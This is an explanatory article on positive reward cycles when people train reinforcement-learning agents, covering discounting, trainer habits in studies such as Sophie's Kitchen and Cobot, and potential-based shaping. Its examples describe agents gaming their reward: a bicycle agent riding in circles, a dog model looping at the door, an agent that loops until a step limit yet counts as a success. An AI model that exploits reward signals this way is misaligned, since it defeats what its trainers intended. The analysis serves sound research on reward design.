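# Positive reward cycles from human trainers who reward progress

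## Reward, discounting and training by human feedback

A positive reward cycle is a sequence of actions that returns a learning agent to where it began with a net gain in reward, so the agent can repeat the sequence and gain again. Such cycles can arise when people train an agent by hand, because trainers often give progress reward, which is reward for a step that seems to lead towards the goal. An agent that adds up this reward may earn more by repeating those steps than by reaching the goal.

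*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with a dog called Fido. His owner wants him to walk along a garden path and into the house without trampling the flowerbeds, so she gives him a biscuit for every step he takes along the path towards the house. She means the biscuit to tell him that he did the right thing. If Fido takes it that way, he eventually learns the whole route, but if he just tries to get as many biscuits as he can, he learns to walk back and forth. He gets nothing for stepping away from the door, but doing so lets him repeat the rewarded steps, so he never goes in. His owner can break the cycle by withholding the biscuits until he is inside, or by punishing the backward steps heavily enough to cancel the reward for the forward ones.

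Fido is a thought experiment, but the arithmetic behind his walk applies to any learner that accumulates reward, as most reinforcement-learning software does.

### States, actions and return

In reinforcement learning, an agent (a robot, or a program that moves a figure around a grid) learns from the consequences of what it does. At each time step, the agent is in some *state*, such as Fido's position in the garden, and takes an *action*, such as a step to the left. The environment then moves the agent to a new state, and the agent receives a *reward*, which is a single number. This number can be negative, so "reward" includes punishment. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions. For each state, it gives either an action or a probability for each possible action. The agent learns by changing its policy to get more reward.

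Researchers usually model this as a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. The reward is normally a fixed function of state and action too, so a step that earns a reward of 1 the first time also earns 1 the hundredth time. This assumption is convenient in most tasks but fits poorly when a human trainer rewards progress.

"More reward" needs a time span. The quantity that the agent tries to make large is the *return*, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones scaled down:

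G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the action the agent is about to take, r₁ the reward for the one after it, and so on. The *discount factor* γ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much future reward counts. At γ = 0 only r₀ counts, and the technical papers call such an agent "myopic", or short-sighted. At γ = 1 a reward in the distant future counts as much as one now.

Suppose an agent receives 0.5 on every step, without end. Its return is 0.5 / (1 − γ), which comes to 50 at γ = 0.99, a sum that Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, also work through. At other discount factors the same stream of reward is worth very different amounts:

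| Discount factor γ | Weight of a reward 10 steps after the next one | Return from 0.5 per step, without end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 3% | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 5 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 50 |
| 1 | 100% | infinite |

Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the value of the stream by ten. The discount applies per step, not per second, so the same γ can describe quite different agents. Knox and Stone point to an earlier project that used γ = 0.99 with time steps of 5 milliseconds. A reward one second ahead was 200 steps away and kept only about 13% of its value, so that agent was much more short-sighted than one would expect from its discount factor.

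Two further quantities build on the return. The *value function* V(s) is the return the agent can expect from state s if it follows its current policy. The action-value Q(s, a) is the return it can expect if it first takes action a in that state and follows the policy afterwards. Subtracting one from the other gives the *advantage*, which MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, write as

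A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

The advantage is how much better an action is than the agent's usual behaviour in the same state. Suppose Fido's usual behaviour earns him an expected return of 6 from the garden gate, and a step towards the house, followed by his usual behaviour, would earn him 8. The step has an advantage of 2. Once he always takes it, it becomes his usual behaviour, so V at the gate rises to 8 and the advantage falls to zero, even though the step still earns him 8. An advantage therefore changes with the policy, unlike a fixed reward.

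### Tasks that end and tasks that go on

In an *episodic* task, an episode ends when the agent reaches a goal or a failure state. A new episode then begins from a fresh starting state, and its rewards do not count towards the return for actions in earlier episodes. In a *continuing* task, every later reward counts towards the return for every earlier action, subject to discounting.

Because the episode ends at the goal, adding the same amount to every reward can change what the agent should do. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2020) gives the simplest reward scheme for an agent that must find its way across a grid: −1 for each time step, and 1 for reaching the goal. Each step lowers the agent's total, so it does best to finish quickly. Adding 2 to every reward makes an ordinary step worth 1 and the goal worth 3. The goal still has the largest single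 reward, but a far-sighted agent should now avoid it, because reaching it ends a stream of rewards of 1 per step. At γ = 0.99, that stream has a discounted value of 100.

In a continuing task with γ below 1, adding a positive constant to every reward raises the value of every state by the same amount and doesn't change the best policy, so only the differences between rewards matter. In an episodic task, whether rewards are positive or negative overall also matters. Designers can often choose which kind of task the agent faces. Knox and Stone turned a goal-based grid task into a continuing one by sending the agent from the goal back to the start and counting the reward it earned afterwards towards the value of its earlier actions.

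### Programmed reward and reward from a person

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer codes the reward function in advance. The agent can call this function as often as it needs to, so it can practise for as long as the computer runs. According to Knox and Stone, researchers rarely set the discount factor γ below 0.9 when the reward is programmed.

The hard part is writing the reward function. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. Nobody knows how to define a well-scrambled egg in terms of the robot's sensor readings, and a rough approximation often produces behaviour that scores well but isn't what anyone wanted. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi describe a simpler case, in which an agent in a boat race got the highest reward by hitting special targets along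 the track, so it did that instead of heading for the finish.

A person who watches the agent can supply the reward instead, using a keyboard, a mouse or their voice. In Knox and Stone's experiments, trainers had two keys, worth +1 and −1. The experimenters told them that pressing faster made the feedback stronger, but not what numbers the keys stood for. MacGlashan and colleagues had people respond to each action of a virtual dog with a slider that ran from −50 to 50. The negative side was labeled with scolding and a mild electric shock, the positive side with praise and treats, and zero with "Do Nothing".

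Unlike coded reward, a human trainer's reward comes late, typically 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event according to MacGlashan and colleagues, so the software has to estimate which action the trainer meant. Knox and Stone's agents spread the reward from each key press over several recent steps. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi add that a trainer may be judging one moment or a whole stretch of behaviour, and the number alone does not show which. Trainers, unlike a fixed reward function, can also change their standards during a session.

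A standard algorithm handles human reward just as it would programmed reward, but the designer still has to pick a discount factor. Knox and Stone were the first to point out that researchers who trained agents on human reward had nearly all chosen lower values than is usual with programmed reward, and that nobody had properly justified the practice. Some used 0.7 or 0.75, and Knox and Stone's own earlier framework, TAMER, used 0.

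Human reward is also scarce. Deep reinforcement learning can take hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for a trainer to watch. The usual solution is a *reward model*, a learned function that predicts the reward or preference a person would give. Knox and Stone's agents trained one from the key presses and then learned from its predictions. Christiano and colleagues instead showed people two video clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. They asked for comparisons rather than scores because they had found that people could make them more easily in some domains. They fitted a reward model to these choices, and a standard algorithm then maximized the sum of the predicted rewards. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agent did.

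### Language models and human ratings

Developers applied the same idea to language models, where it is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI described the version that became the template in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. The company hired 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers for the language model to imitate. The contractors then ranked different replies to the same prompt, and the researchers used these rankings, which covered about 33,000 prompts, to train a reward model that gives each reply a score. The gap between two scores determines the predicted chance that a person prefers one reply to the other. A gap of zero means even odds, and a gap of 1 means about a 73% chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring reply. In the last stage, the language model replied to about 31,000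 further prompts, the reward model scored these replies in place of the contractors, and an algorithm adjusted the language model so that its replies scored higher.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the method, describes an unusual form of reinforcement learning. The prompt serves as the state, and the entire reply counts as one action. The reply receives one score, usually with γ = 1, and the episode ends. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from where it started. Because a standard episode has only one step, the model cannot go back and earn reward for making the same progress again. However, developers can also treat a conversation of many turns as one long task, and some reward models score the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. After a language model's initial training on text, developers now combine training on human preferences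 with other methods, such as reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

### Two objectives

Knox and Stone draw a distinction that applies to all of these systems. The *task objective* is what the trainer wants done, and the *learning objective* is what the algorithm maximizes, for instance the discounted sum of the trainer's reward. An agent can do very well on the learning objective and still fail at the task, so that a very good learner looks to its trainer like a poor one. With programmed reward, the designer is to blame for writing the wrong function, but a human trainer may judge every step correctly and still get this result, because the algorithm adds up rewards that the trainer meant as judgements of behaviour. How much harm this does depends on how far ahead the agent counts reward, whether reward stops at the goal, and what people actually reward during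 training.

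## How people hand out reward when they train an agent

Three easily confused habits of human trainers could help an agent find a positive reward cycle. Fido's owner gives *progress reward* when she hands him a biscuit for a step towards the house. If she praises him for looking at the door, hoping he will go through it, she gives *anticipatory reward*, which is reward for something the agent is about to do or should do next. If she calls "good dog" every few seconds and seldom scolds him, she shows *reward positivity*, the tendency to give more positive than negative reward. A trainer can have one habit without the others. For example, an owner who scolds every backward step as firmly as she praises every forward one rewards progress, but her positive and negative rewards may well cancel out.

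### Sophie's Kitchen

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006), Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal reported what they believed to be the first study of how people want to teach an agent of this kind. They built a video game in which a simulated robot called Sophie learns to bake a cake. Sophie stands between a shelf, a table and an oven, and can turn left or right, pick up an object, put it down, or use it on another object. To succeed, Sophie must put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them with a spoon, move the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. The kitchen has about 10,000 possible states. Some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, end the attempt with a reward of −1 and return Sophie to the start.

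Sophie learned by Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the action-value Q(s, a) of each action in each state and corrects the estimate after every step. The discount factor was 0.75, so a reward lost a quarter of its value with each step of delay. One workable recipe takes 28 actions, so at the first step a reward for the finished cake counts for only about 0.04% of its full value. The trainer's feedback along the way therefore had far more effect on Sophie's early choices.

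Eighteen people played. They rated their experience with machine learning at 3.7 out of 7 on average, so they knew more about it than most people would. They could send Sophie a reward from −1 to 1 at any moment by dragging the mouse up or down. The researchers told players that these rewards were feedback and that players could not tell Sophie what to do. Players could also click on an object to show that a reward was about it. The researchers added these clicks only to find out what people meant, so the algorithm ignored them and treated every reward alike. Players trained Sophie for as long as they liked, and then received between $5 and $10 depending on how much of the cake Sophie could bake alone.

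Seventeen of the 18 teachers succeeded, so whatever habits they had did not stop Sophie from learning at this discount factor. Thomaz and colleagues were studying the teachers and did not test for reward cycles.

### Rewarding what comes next

If players had used the object clicks as feedback, their rewards would have concerned the object Sophie had just used. For 8 players, fewer than half of the rewards did. The researchers also found a clearer test using the bowl and the tray, which start empty on the shelf and which no sensible recipe puts back there empty. A positive reward on the empty bowl while Sophie faces the shelf therefore cannot be praise for something Sophie has done to the bowl, and it most naturally means "pick this up". Fifteen of the 18 players gave rewards of this sort.

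In interviews, many players confirmed that they had used the clicks to point Sophie to the next object. Others had never understood what object rewards were for, so some of the clicks may reflect confusion. Many people also stopped using object rewards during the session once they noticed that these worked the same as ordinary ones. The study is good evidence that people try to guide an agent through its reward signal when the interface lets them point. It can't show how much of their ordinary reward was anticipatory, because a click on the background looks the same whether the player is praising the last action or encouraging the next.

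Anticipatory reward could create a cycle because Q-learning credits a reward to the action the agent has just taken. Suppose that Sophie turns to the shelf and the trainer rewards the bowl to get Sophie to pick it up. The algorithm credits that reward to the turn. Sophie can therefore earn reward without ever touching the bowl, and if the trainer keeps coaxing, Sophie can turn away, turn back and earn it again. This follows from the algorithm, but the researchers did not see it happen.

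Anticipatory feedback can also be negative, and then it should work against a cycle. In *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended*, Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2012) report that during informal tests of TAMER, the framework with γ = 0, they noticed people responding to actions that had not yet happened. They suggest that trainers react to what they infer a robot intends, much as one would shout at a child walking towards a dangerous street or a dog inching towards a steak before either has done anything wrong. Such a warning makes the approach less valuable to the agent.

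Knox and colleagues built a version of TAMER that separates feedback on the robot's current action from feedback on its planned one. Their robot, Nexi, speaks the name of its next planned action while still carrying out the current one. The trainer has two buttons for judging the current action and two for judging the planned one. The software credits feedback on a plan to the planned action, which removes the error in the Sophie example. This was a prototype, and they had not yet compared training with and without the extra buttons.

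Thomaz and Breazeal made such a comparison in the kitchen game in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, a follow-up with the same main title. They gave people a way to guide Sophie that was separate from the reward signal, and learning improved on several measures. MacQuarrie (2012), in a short summary of a later article by the same pair, reports that the number of actions needed fell by 39%. People evidently had useful guidance to give, but we can't tell from the improvement how much harm misplaced rewards had been doing, because the guided Sophie also had information that the other version lacked.

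### More praise than punishment

In the original kitchen study, 69.8% of all rewards were positive. The imbalance was already there in the first quarter of training, when Sophie still behaved badly, although Thomaz and colleagues had first assumed that the agent was earning more praise as it improved. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone then examined records from two of their earlier experiments, in which people had trained TAMER agents. In one, 27 people taught an agent to play Tetris, and in the other, 19 people taught a simulated car to rock back and forth between two hills until it could reach the top of one. Of the 46 trainers, 45 gave more positive than negative reward in total, and one gave equal amounts.

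| Task | Trainers | Discount factor γ | Balance of reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophie's Kitchen | 18 | 0.75 | 16 trainers gave mostly positive rewards in the first quarter |
| Tetris | 27 | 0 | All 27 positive overall |
| Mountain car | 19 | 0 | 18 positive overall, 1 even |
| Grid world | 42 | 0 to 1 | 28 positive overall |

The most lopsided results come from agents with γ = 0, which are too short-sighted to exploit a cycle. The grid-world trainers, whom Knox and Stone recruited later, were less uniform. Most of those with far-sighted agents gave more negative than positive reward. The early counts are therefore a good guide to how people treat short-sighted agents, but they don't reliably predict what people will do once an agent starts repeating a cycle.

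The figures also measure slightly different things. The kitchen percentages count rewards but ignore their size, although players could send anything from −1 to 1. If the average punishment had been about 2.3 times as large as the average positive reward, the total would have been zero. Knox and Stone added up the values, which is closer to what a reward-maximizing agent responds to. But a total for a whole session does not show whether any particular sequence of actions brings a net gain. Knox and Stone argue that an agent usually has many ways to return to where it was, so if most reward is positive, at least one of them will probably bring a net gain.

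These counts also don't establish that people were rewarding progress. Sophie's trainers gave an average of 0.77 rewards per action, and Sophie received a positive reward for roughly every two actions. Baking a cake takes far more than two actions, so nearly all of the praise must have come before the goal was reached. But a trainer who praised everything would produce the same numbers as one who praised only the useful steps. The dog-training experiments by Ho and colleagues are better evidence on whether people reward progress.

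### Why trainers lean positive

Eight of the 27 Tetris trainers had agents that could not clear ten lines in a game, and many of these agents averaged less than one. All eight trainers still gave more positive than negative reward, which makes it hard to argue that trainers were simply praising good work. Some of that praise may have been fair, because a hopeless game can contain sensible moves, and a trainer may be comparing a move with the agent's earlier play.

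Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people treat the agent as a social being that needs encouragement, and may feel bad about punishing it. Several of their players said they expected Sophie to learn better from positive feedback. The researchers also consider that punishment may have seemed to have no effect. A Q-learning agent doesn't visibly react when punished, so a trainer could easily conclude that Sophie was ignoring the punishment and stop using it.

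These explanations differ on when the positive lean should appear. A person who wants to encourage Sophie, or who believes in praise, should lean positive from the start. A person who gives up on punishment should begin with a more even mixture and move towards praise. In the first quarter of the session, 16 of 18 players already leaned positive, which counts against disappointment with punishment as the main cause. It doesn't rule that explanation out, because a quarter of a session may be long enough for a player to give up on punishment.

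Thomaz and Breazeal's later experiments give some support to the idea that players used rewards to encourage Sophie. MacQuarrie reports that when players could direct a reward at the robot itself, the numbers of positive and negative rewards evened out. This would be expected if players had been using the ordinary reward signal to cheer Sophie on and now had a better way to do it. In another version, Sophie responded to punishment by undoing its last action where it could, and players felt less ignored. Some players had probably felt ignored before, but this doesn't show that they had praised Sophie so much for that reason.

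The motives also overlap, since a person who thinks praise teaches better has good reason to be encouraging, and interviews after the game can't cleanly separate the two. In a reward cycle, each motive would leave a different gap for an agent to exploit. General encouragement rewards the agent for continuing in any direction, and even for dithering. A trainer who has given up on punishment may reward only the right steps but no longer punishes the wrong ones, which is the gap Fido exploited in the garden. A robot that visibly reacted to punishment might persuade this trainer to use it again, but there is less reason to think it would change how an encouraging trainer behaves.

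### How feedback changes over time

Trainers also change how often they give reward. Thomaz and colleagues expected their players to tire and give less reward as the session went on, an expectation based partly on earlier experience with an agent called Cobot.

Cobot was a software agent in LambdaMOO, a text-based virtual world where people met to chat. Every few minutes it chose one of nine actions, such as raising a topic, introducing two users to each other or staying silent. Users could reward or punish it with typed commands, and a hug also counted as mild reward and a spank as mild punishment. Over five months Cobot made 63,123 of these choices and received feedback on 3,171, or about 5%. Of the 254 users who gave feedback, 218 did so 20 times or fewer.

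Of the few users who took the training seriously, the most active gave feedback 594 times and clearly preferred "roll calls", a word game in which people announce in turn that they agree with something. Cobot learned to choose roll calls for this user with a probability of 0.99. As Cobot learned this preference, the user gave feedback less often, and the average reward across all users also fell. The falling reward did not mean that Cobot was getting worse. Its designers concluded that people see little need to keep praising behaviour that already suits them. They also thought that tastes had shifted, because LambdaMOO's users prized novelty and could tire of something they had once enjoyed.

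Unlike Cobot's users, Sophie's trainers gave more and more rewards per action over the first three quarters of training, and by the third quarter many were giving about one reward for every action. Thomaz and colleagues think people gave more once they saw their feedback was working, which usually became clear only when Sophie restarted after a failure and did better. The settings were also very different. Sophie's players had one session to get a cake baked, and their pay depended on the result, while Cobot's users had no goal to reach and could leave whenever they liked. Both patterns are consistent with people giving feedback when they think it will still make a difference.

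If trainers do stop rewarding familiar behaviour, a cycle might run out of reward by itself. Whether it does depends partly on how the software treats a trainer's silence. In Knox and Stone's grid world, the reward model learned from every step, including those for which the trainer pressed no key, so silence pulled the predicted reward towards zero. When they built reward models from the mountain-car records, Knox and Stone updated the models only where a trainer had given reward. Such a model learns nothing from silence, so it can keep predicting reward for a step long after the trainer has stopped giving it.

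## How rewarded progress becomes a loop

Whether a route back to the starting point is a positive reward cycle depends on a discounted sum of rewards. Suppose an agent starts in state s₀, takes action a₀, arrives in s₁, and carries on until action aₙ brings it back to s₀. If F is the trainer's feedback for each step, the condition, which Ho and colleagues take from Ng, Harada and Russell's *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), is

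F(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γF(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … + γⁿF(sₙ, aₙ, s₀) > 0.

Some of the rewards in a loop can be negative as long as their total is positive. Even then, the agent will repeat the loop only if doing so yields more reward than finishing the task.

### One step from the door

In a numerical version of Fido's walk to the house, he stands one step from the door. Each step towards the door earns him a reward of 1, including the last one, which takes him inside, and each step back earns 0. Going inside ends the task, so he gets no reward after that. His owner keeps giving the same rewards however often Fido repeats his steps.

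If Fido goes in now, his return is 1. If he steps back he gets nothing, but he then earns 1 for stepping forward, which puts him one step from the door again. Doing this forever gives him

0 + γ + 0 + γ³ + 0 + γ⁵ + … = γ / (1 − γ²).

Looping beats going in when γ / (1 − γ²) > 1, which is equivalent to γ + γ² > 1. This holds when γ is greater than (√5 − 1)/2, about 0.618.

| Discount factor γ | Going in now | One loop, then going in | Looping forever |
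|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 0.618 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1.71 | 4.7 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 1.97 | 49.7 |

At γ = 0.5 the cycle still brings a net gain of 0.5 per round, so it meets the formal condition, but Fido goes in because going in has a higher discounted return. When γ is above 0.618, even a single loop is worthwhile. The loop returns him to where he started, where he faces the same choice, so he loops again.

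If the path is longer, a far-sighted Fido walks straight along it and starts looping only at the end, where one more step would stop the rewards. Each step forward earns him 1, while looping earns him 1 for every two steps, so he has no reason to turn round earlier. His owner therefore sees him approach the door faultlessly and then refuse to go through it.

### Which agents loop

Heavy discounting, which means a low γ, protects against the loop. At the door, a dog that cares only about the next biscuit goes straight in, because going in earns a reward of 1 immediately and stepping back earns 0. To loop, Fido has to give up a biscuit now to get more later, and only a patient dog, with a high γ, will do that.

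Papers also use "discount rate" in opposite senses. Ho and colleagues call γ itself the "discount rate", so a high rate means that the future counts for a lot. Knox and Stone write that a higher γ gives a lower discount rate. A warning about "high discount rates" could therefore refer to agents that give the future a lot of weight or to agents that give it little, so it is safer to state the value of γ.

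With programmed reward, γ is normally 0.9 or higher, which is well above the threshold in this example. The threshold depends on the length of the loop and the reward for each step. If Fido had to take three unrewarded steps to get back into position for one rewarded step, looping forever would be worth γ³ / (1 − γ⁴), and he would prefer it to going in only if γ exceeded about 0.82.

### A limited number of steps

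A time limit stops Fido from earning reward endlessly, but he can still loop first and go in last. Suppose γ = 1 and he knows he has exactly 11 steps. Going in at once earns him 1. Stepping back and forward five times earns 5, and going in on the eleventh step brings the total to 6. At γ = 0.9, the same plan has a discounted total of 3.4, still far more than 1. Someone who checked only whether Fido was in the house at the end would count this as a success, although he had wasted ten of his 11 steps looping.

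This plan requires Fido to keep count of his steps. Many learning agents choose their actions from their current state alone. Unless that state includes the time left, such an agent can't turn back at the door on step 1 and go through it on step 11. At γ = 1, its best fixed rule is to turn back every time, which earns 5 and never gets it inside.

Limiting how far ahead the agent plans is different from limiting the length of the task. Ho and colleagues list the learner's planning horizon among the things that determine whether a cycle matters. If Fido looks only two steps ahead, he compares 1 for going in with γ for stepping back and forward, and he goes in. If he looks three steps ahead, he can also plan to step back, step forward and then go in. This plan is worth γ + γ², so he prefers it when γ is above 0.618. If he makes a new three-step plan after every step, he steps back, comes forward,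 and finds at the door that the same plan is again the best, so he keeps planning to go in two steps later but never does.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

An agent did something very similar in Randløv and Alstrøm's *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998). They wanted a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. The program learned with Sarsa, a close relative of the Q-learning method that Sophie used in the kitchen game. A beginner that keeps falling over is very unlikely to reach a distant goal by chance, so Randløv and Alstrøm gave the program extra reward along the way. This practice is called *shaping*, a term from behavioural psychology.

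In the first experiments, the agent received a reward for riding the bicycle towards the goal and no punishment for riding away. It rode in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point. If the goal is far away, one lap of a circle with a radius of 20 metres brings the bicycle about 40 metres closer and then takes it 40 metres back. The agent therefore collected reward on the half of each lap that approached the goal and lost none on the other half.

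Randløv and Alstrøm also point out that a bicycle is physically very stable when it rides in a circle of a certain size. Some of the circling may have come from the agent's need to stay upright, so the case does not isolate the effect of the reward. But the agent was also rewarded for circling, so it had no incentive to stop once it could balance. Randløv and Alstrøm had written the reward as a formula. Later experiments measured whether people who give rewards by hand produce the same pattern.

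### Larger final rewards and penalties

Fido's owner could give a larger reward for going in. If she gives R instead of 1, he goes in when R is greater than γ / (1 − γ²), the value of looping forever. R must be above 4.7 at γ = 0.9 and above 49.7 at γ = 0.99. In the second case, a trainer whose only positive key gives +1 would have to press it 50 times as Fido crossed the threshold. At γ = 1 no final reward is large enough, because waiting doesn't reduce it and he can loop for as long as he likes before collecting it.

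She could get the same effect by reducing the rewards for the earlier steps, and Ho and colleagues point out that a teacher can always remove a cycle this way. If the reward for going in stays at 1, the reward for each earlier step must be less than 0.21 at γ = 0.9, or less than 0.02 at γ = 0.99. This weakens the guidance the rewards were supposed to give a beginner.

Alternatively, she could punish the step back. If it costs p, looping forever is worth (γ − p) / (1 − γ²), and going in is better when

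p > γ + γ² − 1.

The penalty must exceed 0.71 at γ = 0.9 and 0.97 at γ = 0.99. It can be slightly smaller than the reward for a forward step because looping also delays the reward for going in. As γ approaches 1, the delay matters less, and the penalty has to cancel the whole reward.

Punishing every wrong step this firmly may still not be enough. Ho and colleagues describe an owner who punishes Fido for entering the flowerbeds but rewards him for leaving them, since leaving is the right thing to do once he is there. If every right step earns +1 and every wrong step −1, stepping straight back along the path is no longer worthwhile. But Fido can step into a flowerbed (−1), come out further back on the path (+1) and step forward again (+1). At γ = 0.9 each round is worth 0.71, and repeating it forever is worth 2.6, so he still stays outside. His owner has judged each step correctly, but she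 has rewarded him for leaving the flowerbed without punishing him for ending up further back.

### Potential-based shaping

Ng and colleagues found a form of extra reward that never makes looping more attractive than it already was. The designer gives every state s a score Φ(s), called its *potential*, which might say how close the state is to the goal. The extra reward for a step from s to s′ is the discounted change in that score:

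F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The designer adds this to the task's own reward. *Potential-based shaping* leaves the best policy unchanged, and the proof is short. Along a route s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted extra rewards are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + [γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains +γΦ(s₁) and the second contains −γΦ(s₁), so these cancel. The same happens with Φ(s₂) and with every later state. Mathematicians call such a sum "telescoping", because it collapses like a folding telescope. After T steps only the two ends are left:

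γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(s₀).

If the episode ends in a state with a potential of zero, the total is −Φ(s₀). If it never ends, the total is also −Φ(s₀), because γᵀ shrinks towards zero (for γ below 1 and bounded potentials). Every policy therefore gains or loses the same amount from a given starting state, so the shaping doesn't change which of two policies is better, or by how much.

In Fido's case, for example, suppose the potential is minus the number of steps to the door, so it is −2 at two steps away, −1 at one step away and 0 inside. With γ = 0.9, the rewards change as follows.

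| Step | Reward for advances only | Potential-based reward |
|---|---|---|
| From two steps away to one | 1 | 1.1 |
| From one step away to two | 0 | −0.8 |
| From one step away to inside | 1 | 1 |

Going in is worth 1. A loop gives a reward of −0.8 and then 1.1, which is worth 0.99 after one step of discounting, so each round gains 0.19. This still meets the formal condition for a positive reward cycle. But a loop also delays the reward of 1 for going in by two steps, which lowers its value by exactly 0.19. Looping forever is worth 0.19 / (1 − 0.81) = 1, the same as going in.

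Shaping alone therefore leaves Fido indifferent. His owner wants him in the house, so she needs to reward that separately, and any reward above zero is now enough. With the original biscuits, the reward for going in had to exceed 4.7.

*Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares the potential to a topographic map. A walker who is paid for each metre of climbing and charged for each metre of descent earns nothing overall from a round trip, whatever the route. Similarly, Fido gains nothing from his detour through the flowerbed, because the penalty depends on where he ends up and not on whether each step was right.

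### The condition on the end state

The proof needs the potential to be zero wherever an episode can end. Suppose stepping into a flowerbed beside the door ends the walk, and the designer gives the flowerbed a potential of 9 because it is close to the house. The shaping total for an episode that ends there includes a term of γᵀ × 9, which nothing later cancels. Fido would receive a bonus for stepping into the flowerbed, and a bigger one for getting there quickly. If the potential is zero at every end state, going into the house and stepping into the flowerbed earn the same total shaping reward, and only the task's own reward differs between them.

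This rule can make individual rewards look very odd. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) describes a grid task in which stepping into lava ends the episode. The potentials are negative everywhere except at the end states, where they are zero, so the agent receives a positive extra reward for stepping into lava. Halfway to the goal, this reward is about 0.5, compared with about 0.12 for the best ordinary step. The total shaping reward over the whole episode is the same either way, so stepping into lava is never the best policy. But an untrained agent hasn't learned this yet, and one of the paper's two potentials more than doubled the deaths in lava early in training.

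### Why other progress rewards leave a gap

Ng and colleagues also proved that no other form of extra reward can guarantee that the best policy stays the same if the designer knows nothing in advance about how the environment works. *ViStep-RL*, a 2026 paper on training agents that work from images, shows why by proving a simpler version of this result without discounting. It treats progress as a level between 0 and 1 and calls a reward "loop-neutral" if it adds up to zero over every route back to the starting level.

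Let h(x) be the reward for going from level 0 to level x. Going from 0 to x and back must pay zero, so the return trip pays −h(x). Going from 0 to x, then to y, then back to 0 must also pay zero:

h(x) + F(x, y) − h(y) = 0.

The reward for going from x to y is therefore h(y) − h(x), the difference between their scores. If a progress reward is not such a difference, the rewards around some loop add up to something other than zero, and going round that loop in one direction or the other may earn a positive total reward.

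*ViStep-RL* applies the test to a reward given at every step for the level the agent has reached, instead of for the change in level. This reward fails the test because even standing still is a loop that earns reward. In a long enough task, an agent can earn more by holding on to partial evidence and never answering than by making steady progress and finishing. Fido's owner would have the same problem if she gave him a biscuit for every second he spent near the door.

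Rewarding progress is safe, then, if the trainer also penalizes lost progress. A human trainer doesn't have to calculate potentials, but her penalties must roughly cancel the rewards she gave, even when the agent retreats by a route on which each step looks harmless. A trainer who mostly praises and stays silent when the agent steps backward doesn't cancel those rewards, and this allows the loop. Other remedies change the agent's task instead of the trainer's feedback, for instance from episodic to continuing.

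### What shaping does to learning

The proof compares policies over whole episodes and does not guarantee that an agent will find the best one. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* showed that a learner with potential-based rewards makes the same updates as a learner without them that starts with the potentials added to its initial action-values. The shaping acts as a first guess about which states are good, which experience then corrects, so it can speed up or slow down learning depending on how good the guess is.

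Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested this on a nine-by-nine grid, where a line of wall or lava with a single opening separates the start from the goal. The agent sees only a small area around itself. They compared two potentials, one based on the straight-line distance to the goal and one on the shortest path that avoids obstacles. On the lava task, agents with the shortest-path potential learned faster than agents with no shaping, but agents with the straight-line potential did not.

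They also tried a bonus that rewarded getting closer and did not penalise moving away, as Fido's owner did. A round trip between two neighbouring squares takes six actions, because the agent has to turn round, and earns about 0.118. At γ = 0.99, repeating it forever is worth about 2.0. Reaching the goal earns just under 1, plus any bonus collected on the way, so the loop's value can rival that of reaching the goal. In 20 runs with this bonus, no agent learned the task.

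Some agents with the shortest-path potential also got stuck in loops on the wall task when they could see only five squares by five, even though the shaping gave looping no overall advantage. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected a side effect of the negative potentials, which give the agent a tiny reward on every step, even for bumping into a wall. They raised every potential by 1 except those of the end states, so that standing still brought a small penalty instead, but agents still got stuck. Evidently an agent can loop without gaining reward from it, for example because it has learned badly or can't see enough. A researcher has to add up the rewards as well as watch the behaviour before blaming a loop on a positive reward cycle.

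## What agents did when they planned ahead on human reward

Knox and Stone tested whether real trainers create positive reward cycles by fitting reward models to people's feedback and varying how far ahead the agents planned. They could then search the models for cycles and watch what the agents did. They started from TAMER, their framework with γ = 0, in which agents do not plan ahead.

### How TAMER works

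Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, based TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) on the idea that an attentive trainer considers an action's long-term effects before giving feedback. Someone who sees a Tetris piece land badly can foresee the trouble it will cause and presses the negative key straight away. If the feedback already accounts for these effects, the agent doesn't need to work them out itself.

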